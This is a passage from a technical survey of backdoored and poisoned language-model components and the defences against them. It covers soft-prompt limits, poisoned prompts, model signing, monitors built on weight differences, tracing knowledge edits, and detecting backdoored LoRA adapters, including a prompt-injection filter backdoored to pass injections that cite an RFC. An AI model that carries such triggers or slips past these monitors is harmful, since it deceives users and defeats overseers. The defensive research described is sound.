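Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) studied these limits in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, using a task simple enough for them to calculate the best possible performance. They trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a different coin, with its probability of heads drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A network trained this way learns to estimate the coin's bias from the flips it has seen.

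The researchers then tried to adapt the networks to a single coin with a bias of 20%. A soft prompt of six vectors made the predictions optimal. None of the 64 possible sequences of six real flips worked as well, so vectors that match no token can achieve more than the best text of the same length.

The second target was a mixture of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with 80%. The sequences were not labelled with the coin that produced them. No soft prompt or other prefix reached the best possible performance, even with 25 vectors instead of six. Full fine-tuning did, and so did LoRA on the transformer.

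After ten heads in a row, an ideal predictor trained on all possible coins gives an eleventh head a probability of 11/12, or about 92%. If only the two coins are possible, the correct probability is 80%. To reach it, the predictor would have to split its belief between two values of the coin's bias and rule out everything in between. A prompt made of flips cannot produce that split, because it acts as extra evidence, and more flips only concentrate the belief around a single value.

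This argument covers only prompts made of real tokens. Soft prompts can put a network into states that no sequence of coin flips would produce, so in theory they could avoid the limit. In the experiments, soft prompts improved the predictions for the two-coin mixture but did not make them optimal.

Genewein and colleagues relate their findings to earlier experiments by Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in which prefixes could bring out skills a model already had but could not teach it new ones. Genewein's group also found a partial exception where, as with the image networks, a simple skill did not have to come from training. A soft prompt brought an untrained transformer close to the best possible predictions for the two-coin mixture, although its performance fell quickly on sequences longer than the 50 flips used to tune the prompt. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, an older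 type of network.

### How much a short prompt can change

The newest of these theoretical studies, *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), proves that a prompt made of ordinary words can hardly change a given transformer's average error per token if the prompt is much shorter than the answer. The prompt may strongly affect the first words, but its influence fades as the answer grows. As a rough illustration, ten prompt tokens make up half of a 20-token context but only 1% of a 1,000-token one.

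They also prove that a prompt much longer than the answer can make the model give nearly the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token.

The proofs do not apply to soft prompts. Yu and colleagues cite work showing that soft prompts can make some transformers memorise a finite set of examples perfectly. Fading influence also gives a checker little reassurance, because a harmful answer, such as a wrong dose or a single computer command, can be only a few tokens long.

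These studies suggest that a small prefix can select and redirect what a model can already do, and can sometimes add a simple skill, but is less suited to teaching a complicated one. This restricts what an attacker can do with a small classifier, but a large language model can already write in many languages, recommend products and issue commands, so an attacker may not need to teach it anything. The mathematical limits come from one-layer models, coin flips and prompts made of words, and none of them gives a size below which a prefix for a large model is safe.

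### Poisoned prompts

A backdoored prompt has to produce normal behaviour on ordinary inputs and different behaviour when the trigger appears. This has worked in practice despite the limits. *PoisonPrompt* (Yao, Lou and Qin, 2023) reported backdoored prompts whose triggers worked more than 90% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by less than 10%.

Someone with a clean prompt for the same task might notice a drop of several points, but a user who has downloaded the only prompt available has nothing to compare it with. The experiments used language models from 2023, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

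Other researchers have found that vectors fed directly into open models can override their safety training.

### Who can supply the vectors

To use a soft prompt or a prefix, someone has to insert numbers into the model's computation after the tokenizer has run. A customer of an ordinary text API can't do this, because the service converts all input into tokens from a fixed list. The service's operator can, and so can anyone who runs an open model. An outsider can do it indirectly by publishing a prompt file that others load, or by tampering with the software that loads such files.

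Image services, by contrast, usually let a customer submit any pixels. Elsayed and colleagues therefore worried mainly about customers who misuse an operator's computers, for instance to solve the picture puzzles that keep automated programs from opening accounts. That misuse harms the operator, whereas a poisoned prompt file harms the people who use the adapted model.

Li and Liang considered it an advantage that one shared model can serve many people at once, each with a personal prefix. But checking the shared model does not check the prefixes. Two customers of the same verified model could get different behaviour because only one customer's prefix contains a backdoor.

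Inspecting the weights can't reveal a malicious soft prompt or prefix, because the weights are unchanged. The model's hash matches, and subtracting the original weights gives zero everywhere. Running the model on its own won't help either, since the unwanted behaviour appears only when the software loads the vectors. The evidence is in the prompt file, and in the model's activations and outputs while it uses that file.

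### Defences

The most direct defence is to treat the prompt file as part of the model. Whoever approves a system can list every file it loads, including soft prompts and stored keys and values, and record each file's source and hash. A 164-kilobyte file is easy to overlook beside 16 gigabytes of weights. Behavioural tests should also use the same prompt file that users will get.

A matching hash won't reveal tampering if the supplier poisoned the file. The checker also can't read a soft prompt like a written instruction. Unusually large vectors are weak evidence of tampering, because ordinary soft prompts can have them too. When Wang and colleagues trained a soft prompt on Meta's LLaMA model for a standard language test, the overall size of its vectors kept growing until the training error levelled off.

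*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) tests a defence for models served through an API that stores earlier queries. An attacker who cannot see the weights has to find a working pattern by trial and error, sending thousands of very similar images. The detector converts each query into a list of 256 numbers and measures its average distance from the 50 most similar earlier queries by the same user. If the distance is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the operator can close the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

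They tested the detector on attempts to make ImageNet classifiers diagnose eye disease and skin lesions. The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can judge the next one, and it starts over after each alarm, so it can raise at most one alarm for every 51 queries. It raised between 83% and 97% of that maximum. In one test, an attacker sent 110,400 queries and set off 1,810 alarms, and could have lost an account at each alarm.

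When the attacker needed far fewer queries, the share fell to between 68% and 89%. Even at 68%, the attack set off 193 alarms over 14,400 queries, still a serious obstacle for an attacker who has to open a new account after each alarm.

These percentages count possible alarms rather than attackers caught, so they are not recall in the usual sense. The test was also easy, because Zheng and colleagues gave the detector unlimited memory and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it and tried to avoid it. The false positive rate comes from a varied collection of photographs, so a clinic that legitimately sends thousands of similar scans might set off more false alarms.

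All the tests used image classifiers, so they do not show how well the method would work on text. The method also detects only the search for a pattern, so it would miss a poisoned prompt file that was finished before the operator received it.

LMSanitator, a defence that Wei, Meng and colleagues published in 2023, deals with the reverse problem, in which the user's prompt is sound but the fixed model contains a backdoor. Some backdoors survive when a user trains a prompt for a new task, because prompt tuning does not change the model's weights. LMSanitator searches for the characteristic output vectors that such a backdoor produces inside the model, rather than trying to reconstruct the trigger, and can then watch for those vectors while the model is in use. The researchers reported 92.8% detection accuracy on 960 models. The defence protects someone who trains a prompt on a model that may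 contain a backdoor, but it was not designed to find a poisoned prompt attached to a clean model.

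## Checking a model against a trusted copy

Someone with a trusted copy of a model can detect any change, even to a single bit, without running the model or knowing what the change does. The simplest method is to compare the hashes of the two files. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, reduces a file of any length to 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of them. Nobody has published a practical way to alter a file and keep its SHA-256 hash, so the comparison would reveal an edit to 6,144 stored weights, or to just one.

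The correct hash has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control, because someone who can replace a model on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the publisher signed it and that it has not changed since.

A model usually consists of several files, so the publisher signs a manifest, which lists the files and their hashes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, explains how to check a manifest. The recipient first decides whether to trust the signer, then validates the signature, recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the list. The model passes only if every hash matches. A file can still change after the check, so the guide recommends verifying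 a model right after the download and again just before loading it.

### Which files to include

A model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. The tokenizer, for example, determines which numbers the model receives for a given text. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation in which one signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets.

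Many models also come with a chat template, a short program that arranges a conversation into the text that the model processes. The template runs at every request, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* reports that altering it can plant a backdoor without changing the weights. A comparison with a trusted copy therefore needs to cover the template, as well as any adapters, soft prompts, stored prefixes and the code that loads the model.

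A checker should also look for files that the manifest doesn't list, since the software might load them anyway. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that model hubs could reject uploads with unlisted components. Its guide also allows for rules unrelated to the signature, such as a ban on pickle files, which can run code when opened.

### Who signs models

Model signing is recent. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*) and formalised the OMS format two months later. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, which the Coalition for Secure AI calls the first major model hub to sign models at scale.

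NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, a guide for customers, explains how to download a model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then run a command that reports an error if anything doesn't match. NVIDIA's software compares checksums automatically when it downloads a model, but customers have to run the signature check themselves.

Other hubs could sign models on behalf of their users. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, signed each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. Kaggle then verified the signature and showed the result to other users.

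The experiment used Sigstore, a free signing service that spares signers from guarding a secret key for years. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the service issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where a company can notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name.

Signatures work well against impostors. In a 2023 demonstration known as PoisonGPT, a security company altered an open model to give a false answer and uploaded it under a name similar to the real maker's. Google (2023) argues that, with signing, such a model would either fail verification or be traceable to whoever uploaded it. But an impostor can validly sign a model under their own name, so a user who checks only for a "signed" badge, and not who signed it, could still be fooled.

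### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that the files have not changed since someone signed them. A model that already contained a backdoor when it was signed would still pass this check, as Gaperon would with its built-in French trigger. Google (2025) states that users can trust a signed model if nobody has compromised the system that trained it. An insider could also alter the model between the end of training and its publication. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication, so that comparing the two records can reveal a change made in between.

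The bigger practical problem is that many legitimate changes also alter the hash. A company may fine-tune a model, merge it with another by combining their weights, or quantize it (store each weight in fewer bits to save memory). A mismatched hash doesn't show whether someone changed one bit or retrained the whole model.

The guide recommends that whoever modifies a model sign the result and record which model it came from. The first of its three maturity levels covers only the integrity of a single model, the second links each model to its predecessors, and the third adds signed details of how the model was made. A signature proves who made a statement, but a dishonest supplier can still sign a false one, such as "we fine-tuned this model on medical records."

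Repeating the modification would be a stronger test. This is realistic for some kinds of quantization, where running the same software with the same settings on the trusted copy produces the same file each time. Repeating a fine-tuning run requires the training data, and even then small differences in the computation usually produce slightly different weights.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that people can upload a modified model to sites like Hugging Face and claim that it is better at some task, without anyone verifying how they modified it. A checker comparing such a model with a trusted copy of its base model knows that the two will differ, and needs to find out how the changes affect the model's behavior.

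### Subtracting one model from the other

The first step is to subtract each matrix of the base model from the corresponding matrix of the modified one:

ΔW = W(modified) − W(base)

A checker can subtract the trusted copy's weights from the model's weights only if both models have the same design and store their weights in the same order. If someone has edited only a few weights, nearly all the differences are zero and the edit stands out. After ordinary fine-tuning, the checker gets billions of small numbers that mean nothing individually. A LoRA adapter is already a difference of this kind, so classifiers for downloaded adapters can work on its weights directly.

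A singular value decomposition breaks each difference matrix into simple pieces and orders them from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece is a rank-1 matrix. The vector v is the input pattern the piece responds to, the vector u is the direction in which it pushes the output, and the singular value σ is its strength.

The small LoRA update from earlier, with the rows (2, 8, 4), (1, 4, 2) and (3, 12, 6), has one piece. Its u points along (2, 1, 3), its v points along (1, 4, 2), and its σ is about 17.1. If the activations entering the matrix are (1, 4, 2), the update adds (42, 21, 63) to the output. If they are (2, 0, −1), it adds zero, although every weight in the matrix has changed. A change can therefore have no effect on most inputs and a strong effect on a few, which is how a backdoor behaves.

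### Watching for new behaviour

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these pieces to monitor a fine-tuned model without its training data. They assume that the strongest directions in the difference correspond to behaviour that the fine-tuning added. In every layer, they decompose the difference for the two matrices that write the results of the attention and feed-forward steps. They keep the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer and 1,280 in a 32-layer model.

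While the model runs, the monitor measures how closely each token's activations align with each direction, using cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. It records the lowest and highest values in normal traffic and flags any input whose value falls outside that range. It then widens the range to include the new value, so the same trigger may not raise a second alarm, and the operator needs to investigate the first.

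False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more traffic. If it has processed n normal inputs from the same kind of traffic, the newest has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can fall faster, because one unusual input may set new maximums or minimums in many directions at once.

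Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They took most of these models from earlier studies and trained the fully fine-tuned ones themselves. They used real and synthetic chat conversations as normal traffic.

| How the backdoor got in | Kinds of trigger | Triggered requests flagged by the end of the reply | False positives on normal traffic |
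|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 5 | 100% for four, 67% for one | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 3 | 56%, 73% and 99% | about 1% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned human feedback | 1 | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The results are strong for LoRA but uneven for full fine-tuning. One possible reason is that a rank-16 LoRA update has at most 16 directions per matrix, so a monitor that follows 20 covers all of them, whereas a full fine-tuning update can spread over thousands. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the one weak LoRA result to trigger words that were already common in the traffic used to set the normal range. The result was much better with different trigger words.

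When the monitor had to decide before the model began its reply, the three figures for full fine-tuning fell to 38%, 47% and 82%. An operator who wants to block harmful replies completely would have to hold back every reply until it is finished.

On five models trained on poisoned human feedback, the monitor caught between 98.7% and 100% of triggered requests, with a false positive rate of at most 2%. A simpler method, which measures only how much the two models' activations differ overall, caught between 11.5% and 97.4%, and a method that needs only API access caught at most 17%. Much of the monitor's advantage seems to come from knowing which directions to watch.

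The researchers also tested whether the monitor could flag questions about subjects that other teams had trained models to "unlearn". It flagged 91% of such questions for a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95% for one trained to avoid harmful content in general, but only 36% for one that had unlearned hazardous biological and computer-security knowledge. So the method can detect broad topics as well as fixed trigger phrases, but not reliably.

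### Auditing a model before use

The same directions can help a checker learn what a model's fine-tuning emphasised. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a large set of conversations through three popular open models and read the ones that produced the most extreme values along these directions. For OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, many of these conversations involved marketing plans or prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Equation solving stood out for Llama, and Chinese political ideology for Qwen.

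OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could trace these topics to a collection of shared chatbot conversations in that data. They had no comparable data for Qwen and Llama, so those findings remain plausible guesses.

This kind of audit can find only behaviour that appears in at least one of the conversations in the set. If none of them contains the trigger, the backdoor produces no extreme value. The method is therefore better suited to monitoring a running service, where an attacker must eventually send the trigger, than to approving a model before deployment.

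The method also depends on having the base model. When the researchers decomposed the modified weights instead of their difference from the base weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to guessing for others. They acknowledge that the method is not robust against an attacker who knows about it.

### Knowledge edits

Some modifications are meant to change a single fact. Researchers developed knowledge editing to correct outdated information without retraining a model. For example, an edit can make a model complete "The chancellor of Germany is" with "Friedrich Merz" instead of "Olaf Scholz". The same tools can insert false facts, bias or backdoors.

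Methods for editing a model's knowledge fall into three main families. Locate-and-edit methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, find the weights that seem to store a fact and change them directly. Meta-learning methods, such as MEND, train a second network to predict the necessary change. Memory-based methods keep the new fact outside the original weights, for example in the prompt. Youssef and colleagues report that ROME changes at most 1% of the weights, MEMIT at most 3.4% and MEND at most 4%.

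ROME adds a rank-1 update to one feed-forward matrix. A checker with the original weights could find such an edit in minutes, because the difference between the two models would have rank 1 in the edited matrix and be zero in every other. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a checker could learn without the original version of the edited matrix.

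They first tried to recover the answer the edit had planted. They edited each test model hundreds of times, changing one fact each time, and saved each edited matrix. Then they put these matrices into the model one after another, gave it the same five meaningless tokens every time, and trained other weights in the edited layer until the model responded with the planted answer. After training on 600 edits, they tested the model on new ones.

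For ROME edits, this method recovered the planted answer 99.4% of the time in GPT2-XL and 91.2% of the time in Qwen2.5, a newer model. Accuracy was slightly lower for most models when the edits concerned types of fact absent from the training set. The method works because ROME makes the planted answer far more prominent in the matrix than an ordinary fact.

Recovering the planted answer does not show which fact was edited. For example, a checker might learn that someone planted "Glasgow" without learning that the edit concerned the headquarters of the Greek army. A separate classifier predicted which of 30 types of fact had been edited, such as a person's employer or a company's location. It was right 65% of the time for GPT2-XL but only 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing.

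The tracing model was trained on edited versions of the same original model. A checker who could obtain that original to make these training examples would do better to subtract it from the model being checked. The method would be more useful if someone with access to the original trained the tracing model once and shared it.

### Reversing an edit

Youssef and colleagues also tried to undo edits without any training. They decomposed the edited matrix itself and removed its strongest components, because they expected the edit to be concentrated there. In GPT2-XL, the strongest component had almost the same direction as the ROME update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several components, and none was nearly as similar to the update.

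A reversal counted as successful if it restored the next token that the original model would have produced. The table shows the best result for each combination.

| Editing method | Model | Planted answer recovered | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 62.9% |
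| MEND | GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 74.4% |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7% | 71.0% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 54.9% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 1.9% | about 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | about 64% |

Restoring the original answer worked most often in GPT2-XL, a 2019 model. In Qwen2.5, about a quarter of the ROME edits remained after the attempt to remove them.

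A checker who doesn't know the original answers can't tell how many pieces to remove for the best result. This hardly matters for ROME, since removing the top 15 came within about two percentage points of the best result in all four models. It also left Llama 3's scores on six standard language tests roughly unchanged. But MEND edits required removing only one piece, while AlphaEdit edits required removing 475 in GPT2-XL and 2,162 in Llama 3, more than half of the pieces in a matrix. A checker would therefore need to know, or guess, which editing method the attacker used.

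Tracing fails most clearly on AlphaEdit, a more recent locate-and-edit method. AlphaEdit avoids making the new answer unusually prominent, so the signal the tracing model relies on is largely missing.

### Detecting that an edit exists

Both techniques start from a matrix that the checker already suspects. To find such a matrix, Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 of the strongest pieces from a matrix and counted how many different continuations the model gave for the same text. GPT-J gave an average of 1.37 different continuations with unedited matrices and 2.46 with edited ones. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, which averaged 1.36 and 1.84. These averages suggest that a detector is possible, but they don't give its recall or false positive rate.

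Another sign, an unusual alignment among the rows of the edited matrix, was obvious in both GPT models but absent in Llama 3. Detection results that come only from older models may therefore not hold for newer ones.

As part of *EditRisk-Bench*, a benchmark for malicious edits, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to tell edited facts from unedited ones using GPT2-XL's outputs and internal activations. It detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy but did not generalise well to editing methods it had not been trained on. It also classifies one fact at a time, so whoever runs it needs a list of facts that someone might have changed.

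Mao and colleagues conclude that edits to the weights are hard to reverse without the original model. This conclusion is more pessimistic than the results of Youssef and colleagues, but Mao and colleagues tested reversal only on edits made through the prompt.

None of these experiments covers small edits in general. The tracing and reversal tests replaced one short factual answer with another, and they assumed that everything outside the edited matrices was unchanged. They did not include backdoors that respond to a trigger, a changed word embedding, or scattered changes to a few thousand weights. The AlphaEdit results show that the tracing model can fail even on edits made by another method for the same task.

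Ordinary benchmarks are a poor substitute for comparing a model with a trusted copy. When Mao and colleagues used ROME to insert false facts into Llama 3, the model's score on a reading test fell from 62.2% to 61.1% and its score on school mathematics stayed at 99.6%. But in a separate test on the same model, only 42% of answers to questions that ROME was not supposed to affect stayed the same. A checker who can run both the suspect model and a trusted copy could compare their answers to the same factual questions, which may reveal an edit that barely changes overall scores.

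## Screening downloaded adapters from their weights

A LoRA adapter file contains only the change to the model, so a checker doesn't need to subtract the original weights to isolate it. The checker can analyse the change without running the model or guessing the trigger. This is most useful to a public hub, which can't test every adapter on enough text to come across an unknown trigger.

A checker can learn a good deal about an adapter's training from its weights. *W2T* (2026) describes classifiers that identified features of the training data, such as facial attributes in a set of portraits, from the weights alone. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) reports that the strongest direction in an image adapter's weights shows what subject it was trained to draw, even if it draws that subject only in response to a trigger. A checker can therefore screen adapters for child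 abuse material without generating any. A backdoor might leave a similar trace, but the checker has to distinguish it from the traces of ordinary training.

### Twenty numbers for each adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers. They expected a backdoor to show up as one or two unusually strong directions, because a rule as simple as "if the trigger appears, give this answer" could dominate the update.

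Their method examines the adapter's changes to four attention matrices in a single layer. Three of these matrices compute the queries, keys and values, and the fourth writes the result of attention back into the vector at each position. The method computes the singular values of the update to each matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. A rank-16 update has at most 16 nonzero singular values, and a standard shortcut finds them from a 16-by-16 matrix, however large the original is. The method then summarises each update with five statistics.

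| Statistic | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | The strength of the strongest direction |
| Frobenius norm | √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) | The overall size of the update |
| Energy concentration | σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | The strongest direction's share of the total |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | How evenly the strength is spread over the directions |
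| Kurtosis | Average of (entry − mean)⁴, divided by the variance squared | Whether a few entries are far larger than the rest |

Suppose one update has the singular values (5, 5, 5, 5) and another has (9, 3, 3, 1). The squares add up to 100 in both cases, so both updates have a norm of 10. In the first, each direction has a quarter of the total, and the entropy is

−4 × 0.25 × log 0.25 = 1.39

In the second, the shares are 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16, and the entropy is

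0.324 + 0.314 + 0.314 + 0.173 = 1.12

Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of directions, which is 4 for the first update and about 3.1 for the second. The energy concentration is 0.25 for the first and 0.56 for the second. The two updates are equally large, but the second depends more on a single direction, which is the pattern the researchers expected from a backdoor.

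Five statistics for each of four matrices give 20 numbers. The method rescales each number by its average and spread among the training adapters, then passes the results to a logistic regression. The regression multiplies each rescaled number by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant to get z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The checker flags any adapter that scores at or above a threshold.

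### A perfect score on familiar attacks

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a separate detector for each of three open models with two to three billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, they used 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones to fit the regression and set the threshold. The clean adapters came from eight public datasets covering instructions, reasoning, question answering, code and classification. Half of the backdoors used a rare word as the trigger, and half used a short ordinary phrase.

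The test used another 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters for each model, and the detectors classified all 300 correctly. Because each detector was tested on only 50 clean adapters, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%.

No single statistic worked well on all three models. The largest singular value and the norm were weak signals, with average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65. The other three statistics did better, at 0.75 to 0.98, but the best one was energy concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. The regression also gave the four attention matrices different importance in each model.

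In the Llama adapters, the strongest direction sometimes revealed the planted answer. The researchers converted this direction into a score for every token in the vocabulary and looked for the attacker's chosen word among the top 20. The word ranked about fifth on average in the most heavily poisoned adapters, but was usually outside the top 20 in the most lightly poisoned ones.

The test adapters closely resembled those used for calibration. All had the same rank, the malicious ones had the same two kinds of trigger, and the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. The detector examined the same layer throughout. In the researchers' tests, changing the layer greatly affected how well the detector separated malicious adapters from clean ones, while changing the rank between 8 and 32 mattered less.

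A new model family needs its own set of labelled adapters. Across about 2,100 adapters from the three families, the researchers found that the base model influenced an adapter's statistics more than the presence of a backdoor did. They also assumed that the attacker does not adapt to the check, and they describe resistance to adaptive attackers as an open problem.

### A weight statistic that failed on a larger model

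Lelle tested a simpler weight statistic on models of different sizes. The adapters turned a chat model into a filter that labels prompts as harmless or as injections (text that tries to override an AI system's instructions). The backdoored adapters made the filter label an injection as harmless when the prompt cited an RFC (a numbered internet standard). Both the backdoored and clean adapters were about 95% accurate on ordinary prompts.

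Each adapter for the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, changes 196 matrices. Lelle computed the norm of the update to each matrix, divided it by the square root of the number of entries to make matrices of different sizes comparable, and took the standard deviation of the 196 results. The standard deviation measures how unevenly the adapter's changes are spread over the model, and an ordinary processor can compute it in under a second.

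All 30 backdoored adapters scored higher than all four clean ones, for an AUC of 1.000. But the lowest backdoored score was only about 1% above the highest clean score, while the clean scores differed from each other by almost 3%.

These results only partly fit the idea that a backdoor appears as a few dominant directions. Entropy was lower in the backdoored adapters, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues would expect, but measures of how far the strongest directions dominate had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. Measures of size were the best signals, although they had been the weakest in the other study. This is possibly because all of Lelle's adapters learned the same task, so the clean updates were similar in size and a small addition stood out. The other study's adapters were trained on eight different datasets, so they probably varied more in size even without a backdoor.

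On the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same statistic had an AUC of only 0.65 across four clean and 19 backdoored adapters. None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70. At a threshold that flagged no clean adapters, the best statistic flagged nine of the 19 backdoored ones.

The main cause was the random seed, which determines an adapter's starting values and the order of its training examples. A backdoor raised the statistic by about four times its standard deviation among clean adapters on the small model, but by only about a quarter of that standard deviation on the larger one, too little to distinguish from differences between seeds. Lelle concludes that adding more clean adapters would not restore the separation.

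On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the statistic scored 0.56, but four other statistics perfectly separated three backdoored adapters from three clean ones. This is weak evidence, because with groups this small a statistic unrelated to backdoors would separate them perfectly one time in ten, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from.

### Rank changes the backdoor and the threshold

Lelle also trained adapters of different ranks for the small Qwen model, using the same amount of poisoned data for each. The table gives the backdoor's success rate and the range of the weight statistic, in units of 0.00001.

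| Rank | Backdoor success | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.8% | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 |
| 16 | 100% | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 |
| 32 | 100% | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 |

The ranges for rank 16 come from the group of 34 adapters, which includes some weaker backdoors. The other two rows are each based on only three clean and three backdoored adapters.

The statistic separates the groups at every rank, but no single threshold works for all three ranks. A threshold of 10.52, which is right for rank 16, would flag nothing at rank 8 and every adapter at rank 32. Adapters normally come with a configuration file that gives their rank, so a checker can select the right threshold if someone has calibrated one for that rank.

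A low rank does not guarantee safety. The rank-8 backdoor still worked about half the time, and the filter was as accurate on ordinary prompts as at higher ranks. But the weight statistic also detected the rank-8 adapters, so an unreliable backdoor is not necessarily harder to find in the weights.

### Probing the adapter's behaviour

Lelle's second check runs the adapter. It puts each of 21 short phrases in front of known injections and records how often the filter labels the injections harmless. It then computes the average rate across all the phrases and the gap between that average and the highest rate for any phrase.

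In one adapter with a weak backdoor, the best phrase worked 53% of the time and the average was 9%. In one with a strong backdoor, the average was 30% and the best phrase was 70 percentage points higher. No phrase worked more than 2% of the time on a clean adapter. An adapter trained on too little poisoned data to create a working backdoor scored as low as a clean one.

The checker doesn't need the exact trigger, because the backdoor also responds to similar phrases. Lelle calls this token-level generalization. A strongly backdoored Qwen adapter, trained with one RFC citation as its trigger, responded to other RFC citations 96% of the time but to similarly formatted citations of other technical standards only 17% of the time. The model had apparently learned to react to the token "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general.

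The same training data had a different effect on Llama. The Llama adapters reacted to the trigger's first word, "per", and even to a meaningless phrase beginning with "perfunctory", which starts with the same token. A checker therefore can't assume one set of probes will suit every base model.

When the probes included at least one RFC citation, both statistics separated the 30 backdoored adapters for the small Qwen model from the four clean ones. Without one, one statistic missed four backdoored adapters and the other missed five. All the missed adapters had weak backdoors, and the weight statistic flagged every one, so the two checks together found all 30 on this model.

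The behavioural thresholds carried over to other models better than the weight statistic did. Without adjustment, they correctly classified all seven adapters tested on the larger Qwen model and all four tested on Llama. But only two of the 11 adapters were clean, so the tests provide little evidence about false positives.

The probes did much worse on a second, unrelated trigger phrase. When no probe resembled that phrase, the gap was 2.9 percentage points for a clean adapter and between 1.9 and 3.1 points for three backdoored ones, so it could not distinguish them. The original threshold of 2.5 points would also have flagged the clean adapter. The average success rate worked slightly better: two of the three backdoored adapters were above the threshold and the third was right at it.

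This check also relies on the task having clear right and wrong answers. For a filter, the wrong label that would help an attacker is obvious. Someone checking an adapter built for open-ended conversation would first have to decide which answers count as suspicious.

### Training a classifier on the full weights

A checker can train a neural network to find the differences between malicious and harmless adapters, instead of choosing statistics in advance. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trains one on adapters' complete updates to the query and value matrices in every layer. For Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, the input for each adapter is 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers.

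PADBench, built to train and test the classifier, contains 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters across several base models, kinds of trigger and variants of LoRA. When the test adapters came from the same attack as the training adapters, accuracy was between 98% and 100%. In one experiment, the classifier reached 97% accuracy with 100 training adapters and 100% with 200.

Accuracy was much lower on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers trained classifiers on one of four types of backdoor and tested them on each of the other three, which gives 12 combinations. In 11 of these, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The AUCs were often much better, ranging from 0.66 to 0.99. In one case the AUC was 0.965 but the accuracy was only 64%, so the classifier ranked most of the adapters correctly but the threshold was in the wrong place.

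Training on three types of backdoor, with a modified training method and a combination of three classifiers, raised accuracy on the fourth type to 90–95%. Variety in the training data therefore seems to matter a lot.

A PEFTGuard classifier trained on rank-256 adapters was 96% to 100% accurate on ranks from 8 to 2,048. It also worked on three close variants of LoRA, but failed on AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank of each update during training. Its accuracy on AdaLoRA was 50% and its AUC was 0, meaning that every backdoored adapter scored lower than every clean one. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters was 100% accurate, so the backdoors were detectable from the weights, but not with the classifier trained on ordinary LoRA.

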